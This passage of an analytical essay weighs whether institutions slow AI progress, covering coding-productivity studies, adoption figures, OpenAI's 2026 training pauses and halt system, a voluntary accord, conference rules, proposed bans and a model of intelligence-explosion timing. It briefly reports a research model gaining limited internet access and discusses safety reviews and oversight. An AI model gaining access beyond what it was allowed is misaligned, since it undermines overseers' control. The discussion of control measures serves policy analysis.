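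Demirer and colleagues explained the pattern with the idea of a weak link: output depends on the step that improves least. They estimated how easily extra code can substitute for human effort at the later steps, and got an elasticity of 0.25, where zero would mean that it cannot substitute at all. A simplified version of their model shows what this implies. Let C be the amount of code and H the human effort that goes into reviewing and releasing it, with equal weights:

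output = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. If C and H both start at 1, output is 1. If AI raises C to 2.8 while H stays the same, output rises to only 1.24. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it to only 1.26. But if AI also made reviewing and releasing 2.8 times as productive, output would rise to 2.8. The limit is severe only while people do the later steps without much help, and the company that He and colleagues studied had already begun to give them more.

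Daniotti and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, found an even wider gap. They trained a program to recognise AI-written code in more than 30 million commits. They estimated that AI wrote 29 percent of Python functions in the United States and raised developers' output by 3.6 percent.

These studies support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that better tools are slow to produce better products. They are weaker evidence about the rest of the economy, because Demirer and colleagues could not measure software that companies write for their own use, and because programmers adopt new tools unusually quickly.

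### A billion users

Four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, more than a billion people use AI, or roughly one in eight worldwide. Consumers helped keep genetically modified crops out of Europe by refusing to buy them, but nothing comparable has held back chatbots. Many people began using them without waiting for employers, schools or governments to decide whether they should.

Narayanan and Kapoor cited an August 2024 study in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Use can become much heavier. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests labelled as AI-written rose from almost none to about 90 percent in little more than a year. Yet in May 2026 Thompson found ordinary economic growth in the United States and unemployment below 5 percent. AI's measured effect on the whole economy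 has been small so far, although access to it has spread very quickly.

### Pauses, promises and professional rules

Some institutions have tried to slow or supervise the development of AI as well as its use. OpenAI paused some of its model training twice in 2026. In *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*, Axios (August 2026) reported that on 18 August the company announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI (November 2026) wrote that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

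OpenAI changed its methods after the second pause. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the barriers. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Staff must review a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

These measures did slow development, and the changes may prove more useful than the delay. But the second pause lasted only 11 days, and OpenAI itself decided when to stop and resume. Both pauses also fell within the seven months in which its agents doubled the share of research tasks they could finish unaided.

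The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary and involves outside auditors. *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026), explains that the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, so the accord is not limited to machines that surpass people. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that six companies have agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may hire auditors before the standards are ready. Neither deadline requires anyone to train models more slowly, though an audit might uncover a reason to do so.

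Professions can adapt faster than governments. AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, so the programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, introduced experimental rules for its 2027 meeting. Under the rules, described in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), each author may make at most five submissions, which are public and carry the authors' names, and one author of each paper must explain the work in a video. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

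The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, up from about 800 for each of the two previous meetings. The rules did not prevent this increase, but they do make it harder to gain credit for a result that none of its authors can explain. The committee responded within a single conference cycle, whereas Brown and Duguid's examples of new institutions took decades to appear. The committee's task was much easier, because it controlled admission to its own meeting and did not try to stop anyone from producing proofs.

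Commitments that could make a company lose its lead have fared worse. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026) reported that critics cited this decision in declaring Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Dafoe's mechanism may explain why such promises are hard to keep. A company can stop for 11 days without falling far behind, but if it stops until its safeguards are good enough, a less careful rival may overtake it.

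A law could bind the rivals too. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but Congress has not passed it. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development.

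### Invention inside the laboratory

Most of the evidence that institutions slow AI shows them slowing its use rather than its invention. When a hospital refuses an unreliable program, for example, the company that made it can go on inventing. Brown and Duguid's cases of reactors and modified crops also showed slower use. Slower use can slow invention indirectly, by reducing a company's income or the data it collects from customers, but the effect may be small if investors keep funding the company and it is the main user of its own programs.

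According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a central difference between the two forecasts is that in *AI 2027* a laboratory develops superintelligence in relative isolation, while for Narayanan and Kapoor progress depends on repeated contact with real users. Which view is more realistic probably depends on the task. A system that drives cars or advises patients has to learn about roads and patients, but much AI research consists of writing code, running it and checking a score, which makes it more like Go than driving.

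AI laboratories also face bottlenecks within their own work. Experiments use scarce computing power, people still have to review results, and nobody has a reliable way to score good judgement. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers how far researchers could get around the shortage of computing power by finding better software for the hardware they already have. Such gains can be large, as AlphaGo Zero showed when it beat its predecessor while using far fewer chips.

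In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord examined how fast the loop could run. He emphasised the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the loop from one AI system to the better one it helps to build. If each generation is twice as capable as the last and always takes a year, capability doubles every year. For capability to grow towards infinity by some fixed date, the generation time has to shrink rapidly towards zero. If the first generation takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, then 12 + 6 + 3 + … adds up to 24 months, and in theory an unlimited number of generations fits into two years.

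Now suppose that a regulator requires a three-month safety review of every generation. The first two generations then take 15 and 9 months, so capability rises only fourfold in two years. The review prevents the runaway, although capability would eventually still double about every three months. A fixed delay that barely affects a slow technology can therefore greatly slow a fast one, provided that the company cannot skip the review or have the system under review carry it out.

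Narayanan and Kapoor might answer that a system does little harm until somebody deploys it. OpenAI's September pause is evidence against relying on this assumption, because the model that gained internet access was still a research model. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably say that connecting a model to tools is a form of deployment, and that OpenAI's new halt system is the kind of control they recommended. But customers, courts and most regulators never see a model at that stage, so the people in the best position to stop it work for the company building it.

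Outside auditors could change this if they have access to unreleased models and the authority to delay them. Casar has proposed going further, calling a ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would apply to invention directly, but an American law would not bind laboratories in other countries, and inspectors would have to distinguish forbidden self-improvement from the coding help that AI researchers already use every day.
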